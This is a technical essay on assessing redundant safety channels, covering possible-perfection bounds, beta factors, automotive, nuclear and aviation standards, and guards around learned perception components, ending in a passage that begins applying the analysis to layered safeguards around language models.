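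Littlewood later chaired a study group for Britain's nuclear safety advisers. Its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), advised engineers to assume that even surprisingly small programs contain design faults. It also rejected claims of extremely high reliability that depend on two software systems failing independently.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the simplicity of the hard-wired backup might have justified a claim that it had no design faults. Regulators would be unlikely to accept this claim as certain, but with enough evidence they might accept it as very probably true. The engineers would then need a way to combine that probability with the primary's probability of failure on demand.

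### Replacing "B fails" with "B has a fault"

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never fail dangerously, however long it operated. They avoid the word "correct" because engineers judge correctness against a written specification. If that specification is wrong, even a program mathematically proved to meet it can fail. A perfect channel may still contain harmless faults.

Let *p*_A be A's pfd and *p*_B the probability that B is imperfect. The system cannot fail on a demand if A succeeds, and it cannot fail if B is perfect. It can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

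$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

The first step assumes the worst case, that an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A. The second step multiplies two probabilities. Engineers may not do this with two pfds, but it is valid here because B's perfection does not depend on which demand arises. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares the situation to drawing balls from two urns. One urn holds every demand the system might meet, and the other holds every program that B's developers might have written. Drawing a faulty program from one urn does not affect which demand is drawn from the other.

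The difficulty function leads to the same result. Every possible B program that fails on a demand *x* is imperfect, so θ_B(*x*) can never exceed *p*_B, and

$$\sum_x Op(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) \leq p_B \sum_x Op(x)\,\theta_A(x) = p_A \times p_B$$

Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 programs that B's developers might have written contain a dangerous fault. Perhaps none of the ten would fail on an easy demand and all ten would fail on the hardest, so B's chance of failing on any demand is at most 1%. This bound holds even if some demands are harder than others for both channels, because it treats every demand as if it were the hardest for B.

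However, *p*_B is usually much larger than B's pfd. If each of the ten faulty programs fails on 1 demand in 1,000, B's expected pfd is 1 in 100,000, but the bound uses *p*_B, which is 1 in 100. With a primary that fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the bound is 10 in a million, whereas the product of the two pfds is 0.01 in a million.

The bound is also an average over the backup programs that development might have produced. If the finished backup has a dangerous fault, the system may be no better than A alone.

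A backup must also cover every demand for which engineers claim credit. According to Hansard (1989), the designers of Sizewell B intended the primary system to protect against all plant faults, but the secondary only against the "less unlikely" ones. Only the primary protects against demands outside the secondary's scope. If these made up 1% of demands and the primary failed on 1 in 1,000 of them, they would add 10 in a million to the system pfd. Using the primary's average pfd here could be too optimistic, because the primary may fail more often on rare events.

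### Evidence that a channel is perfect

Engineers can estimate A's pfd by testing it on random demands, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to about 1 in 10,000. The case for B's perfection depends more on analysis. Engineers can write B's safety requirements in mathematical form, prove that the program meets them, and have a computer check the proof. They must also examine B's sensors and other equipment, because the claim of perfection covers the whole channel.

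Littlewood and Rushby think the probability of imperfection after such work could credibly be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but acknowledge that nobody has experience estimating it. A single failure in the final tests would invalidate the claim, and engineers would have to replace the channel.

Ordinary programming does not come close to these figures. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, only 6 of the 27 programs never failed in a million tests, so at least 78% were imperfect. A backup with a 78% chance of imperfection would lower the bound by less than a quarter compared with having no backup.

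### What an assessor believes about both channels

Nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them can depend on each other. As with two uncertain pfds, multiplying the average estimates gives too low a figure if a single mistake would affect both estimates.

Littlewood and Rushby think only hard demands and common causes could produce this kind of dependence. They argue that hard demands should not matter, because a computer-checked proof covers hard cases as well as easy ones, so seeing A fail often on one kind of demand is no reason to doubt B's perfection. This is convincing for a channel's logic but less so for its sensors, since an assessor who sees a camera network fail in fog has good reason to ask whether fog also affects the lidar.

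Common causes, such as a misunderstood requirement, remain. Littlewood and Rushby handle them by setting aside a probability *C* that something has gone wrong that affects both channels, and assuming that the system then fails on every demand. If this accounts for all the dependence between the assessor's beliefs, the bound becomes

$$C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B \approx C + P_A\,P_B$$

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessor's average estimates for the two channels. In their example, *C* is 1 in 100,000, A's pfd is 1 in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect:

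$$0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00002$$

The total is 20 in a million, and half of it comes from *C*. Making A ten times less likely to fail and B a hundred times less likely to be imperfect would cut the product from 10 in a million to 0.01 in a million. The total would fall only to 10.01 in a million, because no improvement to the channels can bring it below *C*.

The value of *C* is therefore important, and it is hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby think 1 in 10 million could be plausible for common causes alone, since the channels share little except their basic safety requirements. They choose a figure 100 times higher so that it also covers any other dependence between beliefs, borrowing the idea from the claim limits that British assessors use. They acknowledge that using one number for both problems may make the method unsuitable for systems that need extreme reliability.

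For the vehicle, a *C* of 1 in 100,000 would use up the whole target before either channel was counted. With a *C* of 1 in a million and A's present pfd of 0.299%, B could have at most a 0.3% chance of being imperfect to meet the target.

### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, avoid the need for *C* by using only the assessor's beliefs about each channel separately. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is also below 1 in 10,000. If both claims are true, the system pfd is below the product of these two bounds, 1 in 100 million. The probability that at least one claim is false is at most 5% + 10%, however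 the two doubts are related, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system pfd is below 1 in 100 million.

This gives a confidence level for a claim, not the probability that the system will fail. The remaining 15% could include very bad systems. In an example from Littlewood and Povyakalo, an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 100. The rule gives 90% confidence that the system pfd is below 1 in 10 million. But the assessor's average for the system pfd could still be as high as 5%, because both claims might be wrong together and nothing limits how wrong they are.

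The bound on the average is much tighter if the assessor can limit how bad each channel could be. Suppose the same assessor is certain that A's pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 and that B's probability of imperfection is at most 1 in 10. Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula then gives an average of at most 5.1 in a million. Their worked example gives 10 in a million, apparently because of an error in one term.

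They also give a sound version of the argument that cautious channel figures make up for dependence. If the assessor raises each average estimate by one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the assessor's beliefs are, the product is an upper bound whatever the dependence between the beliefs. If each standard deviation is four times its average, the bound is 25 times the product of the original averages, or 17 times with a tighter version of the formula.

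These methods address dependence between the assessor's beliefs about two numbers, but they do not remove actual common causes of failure. The assessor's doubt about each channel still has to include a possible wrong requirement or shared fault.

### Backups that are almost perfect

Testing is a poor way to show that a channel is perfect. A program that fails on one demand in a trillion will almost certainly pass as many tests as anyone can run, just as a perfect one will. In the worst case, therefore, even endless clean tests do not increase confidence in perfection. Zhao and colleagues respond by asking for slightly less. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its pfd is below some very small number ε. If *p*_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

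$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} \leq \varepsilon\,(1 - p_B) + p_A\,p_B$$

Hard demands matter again in the first term. B's rare failures might all occur on demands on which A also fails, so the term gives no credit for A's reliability. But these failures contribute at most ε.

Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing ε so that a quasi-perfect channel would probably never fail during its working life. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of never failing if its pfd is 1 in 10,000. In this formula, though, ε has to be well below the system target. An ε of 1 in 10,000 would be useless for a target of 1 in 100,000, because the first term alone could be nearly ten times the target.

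The benefit is that clean tests of B now count. In one of their illustrations, ε is 1 in a million and A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000. B comes from a process in which at least 90% of programs are perfect, and at least 7.4% fail on more than about 1 demand in 730. The assessor is 95% sure of each of these three statements about A and B. The bounds below on the system pfd hold with at least 85% confidence:

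| Clean tests of B | Largest chance that B is not quasi-perfect | Bound on system pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 5.7 in a million |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 3.5 in a million |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 1.0 in a million |

The first thousand tests help because they would expose most of the programs that fail often. The programs that pass might fail only slightly more often than once in a million demands, and it takes millions of tests to rule those out.

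### What needless action by the backup costs

A brake that is always on never fails to brake for an obstacle, so it would count as perfect in every calculation above. Engineers therefore need a second claim about how often B acts when it should not.

Littlewood and Rushby put both kinds of failure into one formula for risk per hour:

$$\text{risk} \leq c_1\,d\,(C + P_A P_B) + c_A F_A + c_B F_B P'_B$$

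The first term is the cost of a missed demand, *c*₁, times the rate of demands, *d*, times the bound on the system pfd. The second is the cost of a needless action by A times the rate of such actions. In the third, *c*_B is the cost of a needless action by B, *P*′_B is the probability that B has a fault that causes such actions, and *F*_B is how often they happen if B has such a fault.

Demands are rare, which keeps the first term small, but B has an opportunity to act needlessly all the time.

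With one demand every 100 hours, the vehicle's channel A alone would miss an obstacle about once in 33,000 hours. Suppose backup B brings the system to its target, and that a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop. The backup is then worth having if it stops the vehicle needlessly less often than once in 34 hours. If a collision is only 100 times as bad, the limit is once in 340 hours. These are break-even points, and few passengers would accept a needless emergency stop every 34 hours.

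The same distinction applies to monitors that raise an alarm. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor would greatly reduce the risk from the primary even if its chance of having a fault that causes missed alarms were as high as 1 in 1,000. If false alarms have serious consequences, the chance of a fault that causes them might have to be as low as 1 in a million. Tests showing that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise a false alarm could relax this requirement to about 1 in 1,000.

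### Using the result with a learned primary

The bound does not depend on how engineers built channel A, so the channel can be a neural network, provided they can measure its pfd over whole demands, such as encounters with an obstacle.

Retraining A is also less of a problem when the backup is perfect. In the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor's coverage fell as the primary network learned, because the monitor handled some kinds of failure better than others. A perfect backup handles every kind, so it does not matter which ones remain. After retraining A, engineers need to measure its new pfd and check that B's safety case still covers the situations the vehicle gets into.

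B has to meet much stricter conditions. It must be simple enough to analyse completely, somebody must be able to state exactly what it has to do, and its inputs must be trustworthy. The lidar brake meets the first two conditions. Its fixed rule would take only a few lines of code, and engineers could prove that the code follows the rule.

The third condition is the difficulty. In fog, the lidar brake misses 10% of obstacles even if its code is flawless, so the channel as a whole is certainly imperfect. That makes *p*_B equal to 1, and the bound is A's pfd. Littlewood and Rushby discuss a similar problem on American Airlines Flight 903, where a monitor mistook real but extreme roll rates for bad data. The monitor worked as specified. The fault was in treating implausible data as a sign of broken equipment. How well such a sign matches the condition it is meant to indicate varies from one demand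 to another, so they say that engineers should assess it in terms of reliability rather than perfection.

For the vehicle, engineers can separate the rule from the measurements it relies on. If A fails, B can miss the obstacle only because the rule has a fault or because the measurements do not show the obstacle clearly enough:

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} \leq p_A\,P(\text{rule has a fault}) + P(\text{A fails and B's measurements are inadequate})$$

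With a 0.1% chance of a fault in the rule, the first term is 3 in a million. If all of B's failures in the earlier example come from its measurements, the second term is 201 in a million. Proving that the code is correct would remove the first term but leave nearly all of the risk.

Engineers might change the rule so that the vehicle brakes unless laser returns from the road surface show that the way ahead is clear, rather than only when the lidar detects an obstacle. Fog or a matt black object would then stop the vehicle because those returns would be missing. This rule would come closer to never missing an obstacle, but the vehicle could hardly drive in fog, and probably not on wet roads either, because they reflect much of the laser light away from the sensor.

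### When the backup needs perception too

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) distinguishes systems by whether their guards use AI. A guard is a layer that checks an AI component while it runs and can override it.

A simple backup can keep a drone inside a permitted block of airspace. However complex the AI that flies the drone, an ordinary navigation system can detect when it is about to leave, and ordinary guidance software can turn it back. Engineers can sometimes make a simple backup possible by changing the task. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians or other traffic.

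A self-driving car on a public road is much harder to guard. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, and engineers can assure that software to a high standard. But if the software gets all its information from the learned perception system, it cannot protect a pedestrian whom that system has missed. The safety check in a Simplex design has the same limitation.

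Simple emergency braking avoids this because it needs only a basic sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers could strongly assure a radar-based version for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. Such a brake would not address many other dangers. An American study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency brakes did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. The brake may also act late and harshly, or cause a rear-end collision.

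They propose a middle layer between the learned driving system and the emergency brake. Suppose the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an obstruction and stop the car abruptly at the last moment. A middle layer with its own learned perception could treat the object as a possible hazard much earlier and have the car change lanes. Engineers would only have to show that this layer makes emergency stops rare enough to tolerate, not that it makes the car safe. Nuclear plants similarly have a limitation system that acts to keep the reactor within safe limits before the shutdown system has to act.

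The middle layer would also leave the emergency brake with demands that are harder than average, because only those that both other layers had failed to handle would reach it. A perfect brake would still handle them all, but one that sometimes fails might fail more often on these demands than its overall failure rate suggests.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as highway driving or city traffic. A selector must then choose the right guard, and it may itself need machine learning. They think choosing a guard is simple enough that engineers might be able to assure the selector, but a wrong choice could switch off the guard that the car needs.

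### Guarding the learned part or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards because of the limits of testing. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about even. Testing would have to run for around 115,000 years to show a rate of one failure in a billion hours this way.

Engineers can claim such low rates for aircraft software because they also understand its design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for some time without failure, it is likely to keep doing so for about ten times as long again. They see no way to gain that confidence in a neural network, since nobody can explain in enough detail why it works. Strong assurance must therefore come from something outside the network.

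Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, present this as a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and argue for the latter. But they concede that a guard for perception may itself have to use AI. Such a guard should differ from the main system, but they know of no feasible way to show that the two fail independently.

Other researchers try to build confidence in the network itself. Zhao and colleagues (2020) describe one way. For each of a set of inputs, a verification tool proves that the network gives the same answer throughout a small region around that input. If that answer is right for every input in the region, the network can be wrong only on inputs outside these regions. The error rate is then at most the share of inputs in real operation that fall outside them. The assessor states how much they doubt this assumption and the tool,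 then uses failure-free operation to reduce that doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby counter that such proofs have worked only for relatively simple networks, not for a self-driving car's object detector. They also point out that a stable answer can be wrong. For example, a network could give the same wrong answer for every slightly altered picture of an overturned lorry.

Their case for guards is strongest where a simple instrument can measure what matters, as with the drone. It is much weaker for a car in traffic, where the guards that engineers can assure cover only some of the dangers. Even with a good guard, engineers need a trustworthy figure for A's pfd, so research on assuring the network remains useful. For instance, if the vehicle's backup had a 1% chance of being imperfect, the target would require A to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, about a third of its present rate.

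### A network with only irreducible error

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that developers of safety-critical networks aim for a version of possible perfection. They divide a network's error into three parts. Estimation error arises because training did not find the best network of the chosen design. Approximation error arises because even the best network of that design falls short of the best possible classifier. Bayes error is the error that no classifier can avoid, because the input does not always determine the right answer. A "possible perfect" network would have only Bayes error.

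Such a network would not be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, because it would still fail on some demands. It could not serve as channel B in their bound, and two such networks could fail on exactly the same demands. Suppose that in 50 demands out of a million, the only sign of an animal is the faint grey patch from the earlier example, which is usually exhaust vapour. Two ideal networks using the same camera would miss the same 50 animals. Multiplying their pfds would give 0.0025 in a million, but the system pfd would be 50 in a million, five times the vehicle's target.

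A different sensor, such as lidar, can resolve some of these cases. In dense fog, though, the image and the laser returns may both contain too little information, so even ideal networks for the two sensors would tend to fail together.

An ideal network could still count as quasi-perfect if its Bayes error were below ε. But ε has to be well below the system target, so such a network would meet the target without A. Engineers would also need evidence that training had removed the other two kinds of error. Zhao and colleagues point to research on finding the network that best fits its training data, but even that network may fail on kinds of demand missing from the data.

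The idea is more useful for the primary channel. Some irreducible error is acceptable there because the bound for a system with a possibly perfect backup depends on how often the primary fails, not on which demands it fails on.

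## What standards and regulators accept as independent

Engineers usually assess independence using official standards rather than from first principles. Most of these standards handle dependence with a score or a list of shared causes to rule out. Nuclear regulators also limit what anyone may claim. These rules were written for equipment that breaks down or contains design mistakes, and they only partly fit a learned primary channel.

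### The beta factor in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method based on the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that hit both channels. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, explain how the model splits a channel's failure rate λ into two parts:

$$\lambda_{\text{independent}} = (1-\beta)\,\lambda, \qquad \lambda_{\text{common}} = \beta\,\lambda$$

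For two similar channels that each have a pfd of *p*, and leaving aside the timing of repairs and tests, this gives

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

The first term is usually much larger than the second. If each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and β is 5%, common failures add 50 in a million to the system pfd and independent ones add less than 1 in a million. The formula is almost the same as the earlier one for two channels with correlated failures, with β in place of the correlation.

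Engineers can work out β by answering a checklist. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, count 37 questions in eight groups, on topics such as physical separation, diversity, maintenance procedures, training and environmental testing. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into β. According to Hauge and colleagues, the result is 0.5% to 5% for decision-making logic, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for actuators such as valves.

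The method gives a separate factor, β_D, to dangerous failures that self-tests detect. If λ_DU is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and λ_DD the rate of detected ones, the rate of common cause failures is

$$\lambda_{CC} = \lambda_{DU}\,\beta + \lambda_{DD}\,\beta_D$$

Self-tests help because engineers may be able to repair one channel before the same cause disables the other. They protect much less against a neural network failing to detect a lorry, because the computer running the network may be working correctly.

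Govardhan Rao and colleagues could not find the basis for the points given to each question. Hauge and colleagues also found the score insensitive. Engineers usually have to improve several answers before β changes, so better separation between two channels may not lower β by itself.

Hauge and colleagues compared assumed values with experience by reviewing some 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They looked for similar components that had failed from the same cause at about the same time. The assumed values here come from an industry data handbook:

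| Equipment | β assumed in 2013 | β suggested by the review |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% |

Several of these values are above 10%, the highest value the IEC checklist can produce. They are uncertain because some installations had no common cause failures in a given group of equipment and others had many. The counting also takes judgement. Of 279 dangerous undetected failures of shutdown valves, 68 (24%) belonged to common cause events. Hauge and colleagues consider such a simple share rather pessimistic because valves that fail together do not always protect the same function.

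In one incident, several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. All of them drew power from one hydraulic unit, which probably had air left in its lines after an overhaul. The incident looked like a typical common cause failure, but Hauge and colleagues recommend modelling a shared component like this separately instead of including it in β, a general percentage.

### Why a hardware score misses shared difficulty

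In a million demands, the hypothetical vehicle's backup fails 1,990 times, and 201 of those failures coincide with failures of the primary. These shared failures are about 10% of the backup's failures but 6.7% of the primary's, so anyone quoting a β for two unequal channels has to specify which channel's failures are the denominator.

The vehicle would probably score well on the checklist, because its channels use different sensors and technology, and separate teams could build and maintain them. Suppose it earned the lowest β for sensors, 1%. Applying that to the backup's failures and treating the rest as independent gives a system pfd of 26 in a million, about an eighth of the true 201. A β of 10% would give 204 in a million, close to the true figure, but only the worst possible score would produce that β.

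The checklist can give a good backup for this vehicle the same score as a poor one. In the earlier variant, where the backup has trouble with matt black objects instead of fog, only 0.2% of its failures coincide with the primary's, but the sensors, wiring, teams and procedures can be identical to those in the fog case. If the vehicle moves to a city where fog is twice as common, the share of the backup's failures that coincide with the primary's rises from 10% to 13%, although no answer on the checklist changes.

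Some checklist answers earn credit for measures that do not prevent both channels from having difficulty with the same inputs. The extended checklist by Govardhan Rao and colleagues includes a question about whether different designers developed the channels without communicating. The programmers in the Knight–Leveson experiment worked under a rule against communicating, and their programs still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

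IEC limits the method to "hardware-related" common cause failures, a restriction stated in the title of the annex that contains it. It would be a mistake to apply the resulting percentage to two channels that both fail because a demand is hard.

### Splitting a requirement between two elements

Car makers follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, in what it calls automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs). Below A is QM, which stands for ordinary quality management. Engineers may replace one strict requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels, a step known as ASIL decomposition:

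| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

The levels mainly determine how rigorously engineers must develop and check each element. A split does not relax the target for random hardware failures, which still applies to the two elements together.

Suppose the vehicle's obstacle braking has an ASIL D requirement. Assigning D to the lidar brake and QM to the camera network resembles the better-channel rule, because the safety argument then relies on the lidar brake. Assigning B to each channel makes the argument rely on both.

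Each element must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. The first condition is already hard for the vehicle to meet. If the vehicle must brake for obstacles in all permitted weather, a lidar brake that misses a tenth of them in fog hardly meets that requirement alone. Engineers can keep the vehicle out of fog or narrow the requirement, but they then need something else to cover fog.

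To support the second condition, engineers carry out a dependent-failure analysis. They look for common causes of failure and for cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes the other fail. Ruling out cascading failures establishes only "freedom from interference", which is not enough for a split. For example, a monitor on its own processor might be free from interference but still use the same faulty camera as the primary channel.

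The analysis covers the shared causes that designers look for when choosing a backup, including development and manufacturing faults, repairs, environmental stress and common supplies of power or information. It is normally qualitative. Engineers identify each plausible cause and argue that a design measure prevents it or keeps it from defeating both elements. For a learned channel, development faults must include faults in the training data. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, point out that data essentially determine how such a component behaves, as instructions do for conventional software.

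The analysis can still miss the hazard from fog, because ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions. In fog, both of the vehicle's channels work as designed but not well enough, so the hazard falls under ISO 21448. A company could have one team show that the channels share no faults and another show that each performs acceptably in fog on average. Neither team will find the 200 joint failures unless somebody examines both channels on the same foggy demands.

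IEC 61508 has a similar rule for design faults. Two sufficiently independent elements that are each good enough for one safety integrity level can together support the next level up, but no higher. One level corresponds to a factor of ten in the permitted pfd, which is far less credit than multiplying the two pfds would give. The factor of ten is about right for the vehicle, where the pair fails a tenth as often as the lidar brake alone, but this is a coincidence. With a second camera network as the backup, the pair would fail about a seventh as often as one network.

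### Claim limits in nuclear safety

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, advises inspectors in its safety assessment principles (2014 edition, revised in 2020) that the claimed probability of common cause failure should generally be no lower than 1 in 100,000 demands. This claim limit, the smallest failure probability that an assessor will normally accept, applies to systems that use redundant or diverse components to achieve high reliability.

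ONR judges the figure to be the best that current data and analysis could support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, the limit may have to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. A company with exceptionally good data may still argue for a better figure.

A limit of 1 in 100,000 would use up the vehicle's whole target, and a learned primary is complex and novel. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the pair would count as only twice as reliable as the lidar brake alone.

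However, a claim limit is meant to stop engineers from claiming more than anyone could support in general. It does not estimate how reliable a particular pair of channels is, and a pair may be worse than the limit. The vehicle's channels fail together on 201 demands in a million, so even the middle limit of 1 in 10,000 would be too optimistic by a factor of two. The same caution applies to the allowance that Littlewood and Rushby make for causes that affect both channels.

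When common causes prevent a system from reaching the required reliability, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects at least two independent safety measures. Adding a measure can take a design past the reliability limit set by common causes, but the engineers then have to justify that the measures are independent. ONR considers computer-based systems too complex for traditional reliability assessment. It directs inspectors to examine them case by case, looking at precedents and, where warranted, an assessment by an independent third party.

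The figure may soon become less prominent. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, has a principle on common cause failure that contains no number. The principle keeps the reasoning that the possibility of a common cause failure limits overall reliability, however many redundant parts there are. Under another principle, using diverse programmable systems can reduce the target for each one, if the design supports a demonstration that they do not share systematic faults.

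The new edition separates key expectations from detailed guidance (ONR, 2026). The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR intended to publish the final version by the end of the year. Removing the number from the principle would not make a stronger claim easier to support.

A draft guide from the US nuclear industry's association (NEI, 2021) describes three methods, including diversity, that plant operators could use to eliminate common causes of failure from further consideration under the regulator's guidance of the time. Doing this for two learned channels just because their designs differ would be dangerous. Gottschalk and colleagues found that changing the network design hardly altered the correlation between two image classifiers.

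### Complex functions and monitors in aviation

Aviation engineers often pair a complex function with a simple monitor and develop the monitor more rigorously. Development assurance levels run from A, the most demanding, to E. Fenn and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which the monitor has level A and the complex function has level C.

The usual guidance allows a conventional primary channel at level A to have a backup at level C if the two are sufficiently independent. Fenn and colleagues suggest that these levels could be reversed for a learned primary, with the simpler backup at level A.

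Current practice limits this relaxation: the complex function cannot go below level C when the whole arrangement needs level A. In 2023, Fenn and colleagues knew of no agreed way to demonstrate the assurance achieved by a learned component. Engineers may also take credit for the arrangement only once. If an aircraft maker has already relaxed the requirements for a landing system because a separate system backs it up, it cannot use a monitor to justify a further reduction for the neural network inside the landing system.

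These levels describe how carefully people develop and check something, not the probability that two channels fail together. The best support for the practice is its operational record. Airbus flight-control systems use diverse software, and Littlewood and Rushby report extensive operational experience with apparently no critical failure where the designers had used diversity.

They also mention the October 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack data caused an Airbus A330 accident. The algorithm had no diverse backup, which shows that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when the rest of the system is diverse.

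### Documents written for AI

Several bodies have issued documents specifically for AI or autonomous systems. Most are guidance or voluntary specifications, and some are still changing:

| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a step below a full international standard |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Published in January 2024 as a technical report, with no binding requirements |
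| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, in three parts | Still in drafting in 2025 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and other products | Third edition, 2023 |
| EASA concept paper | Machine learning in European aviation | Second issue, 2024; consultation on formal rules opened in November 2025 |
| ASTM F3269 | Run-time assurance for aircraft | 2021 edition |

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so it covers hazards from both malfunctions and poor performance, which different teams might otherwise handle separately. Developers can use measures such as redundancy and monitoring to contain a learned component's errors, but they have to justify these measures in a safety argument.

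TR 5469 describes similar options for industry in general, including redundant channels of different designs and a conventional function that keeps an AI component within safe limits. TS 22440 is meant to turn this kind of advice into requirements.

Under UL 4600, a developer must write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and have it independently assessed. If the argument relies on redundancy, the assessor can challenge the claim that the channels do not fail together. But the standard sets no acceptance threshold for joint failures, so the developer proposes one.

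EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, focuses mostly on assurance of the learning process. The applicant must then judge whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection, such as monitoring with a conventional backup. Because the backup is meant to cover what the other evidence leaves uncertain, the applicant needs to know which demands that uncertainty affects.

ASTM F3269 is the most specific about architecture. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, describe it as a framework for using checks during operation as an alternative to assurance at the design stage, for functions that nobody can fully assure. They set out three claims that engineers must support when a monitor can hand control from an AI component to conventional control logic:

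1. The monitor detects that the system has left defined bounds, and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The conventional logic can then avoid an unsafe state.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the conventional logic fail.

Dependence does not matter if all three claims hold on every demand. In practice, the first two hold with some probability, and the second must hold for the states in which the AI leaves the system. A fallback that succeeds from 99.9% of ordinary driving states may succeed much less often from these states.

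Winther and Fredriksen also argue that continued learning by the AI makes no difference to the safety layer, because the layer treats the AI as a black box. This follows only if the safety layer can handle everything the AI might do. The monitor in the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues could not, so its coverage fell as the network learned.

### What an assessor should still ask for

An assessor can follow any of these documents without learning how often the backup fails when the primary fails, which determines whether the backup is good enough. The developer should report this rate from a paired test, along with the underlying counts, even if the standard accepts a score or a qualitative argument.

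A score is easy to check against such data. If the vehicle's β were 1%, about one of the backup's next 100 failures would coincide with a failure of the primary, compared with about ten at the true rate. Five or more coincident failures would be strong evidence against the score, since a pair with a β of 1% would produce that many less than 1% of the time. Collecting 100 backup failures takes about 50,000 random demands, far fewer than the 300,000 needed to demonstrate the system target.

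When a developer splits a requirement between elements, the assessor should ask which demands each element can meet alone, to the original requirement, and how common the remaining demands are. The answer must include conditions in which nothing has malfunctioned. A single list of hard conditions, with both channels' failure rates for each, would connect the analysis of malfunctions to the analysis of performance.

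For every claim of independence, the developer should state which version of the learned primary channel and which demand profile the claim is based on. The developer should also state in advance which changes, such as retraining the network, would invalidate the claim.

Finally, the assessor should trace where else the safety case relies on the same backup. If the developer has already used the lidar brake to justify a looser requirement for the camera network, they cannot also use it to argue that the network is unlikely to cause harm and that the pair therefore needs less testing. If the developer cannot provide any of this evidence, the backup may still be useful, but the assessor can give credit only for the better channel. For the vehicle, that means a system pfd of 2 in 1,000.

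## Layered safeguards around general-purpose AI models

Companies that run large language models usually put several layers of safeguards around them. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. An input filter screens what users send, an output filter screens the model's answers, and a second model may review answers or actions before they take effect. A demand here is a request or proposed action that will cause harm unless at least one layer stops it. The safety-trained model is the primary channel, and the other layers are its backups.

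The covariance formula for two channels applies to any pair of these layers. The hypothetical vehicle's backup had a different sensor and no learned parts, but most layers around a language model take the same text as input. Several are often language models too, trained on similar data and sometimes adapted from the same original model.

### The argument for several alignment techniques

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system act as its developers intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that no single technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. They therefore favour defence in depth, which combines several techniques, each meant to be sufficient if the others fail. Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to the same principle.

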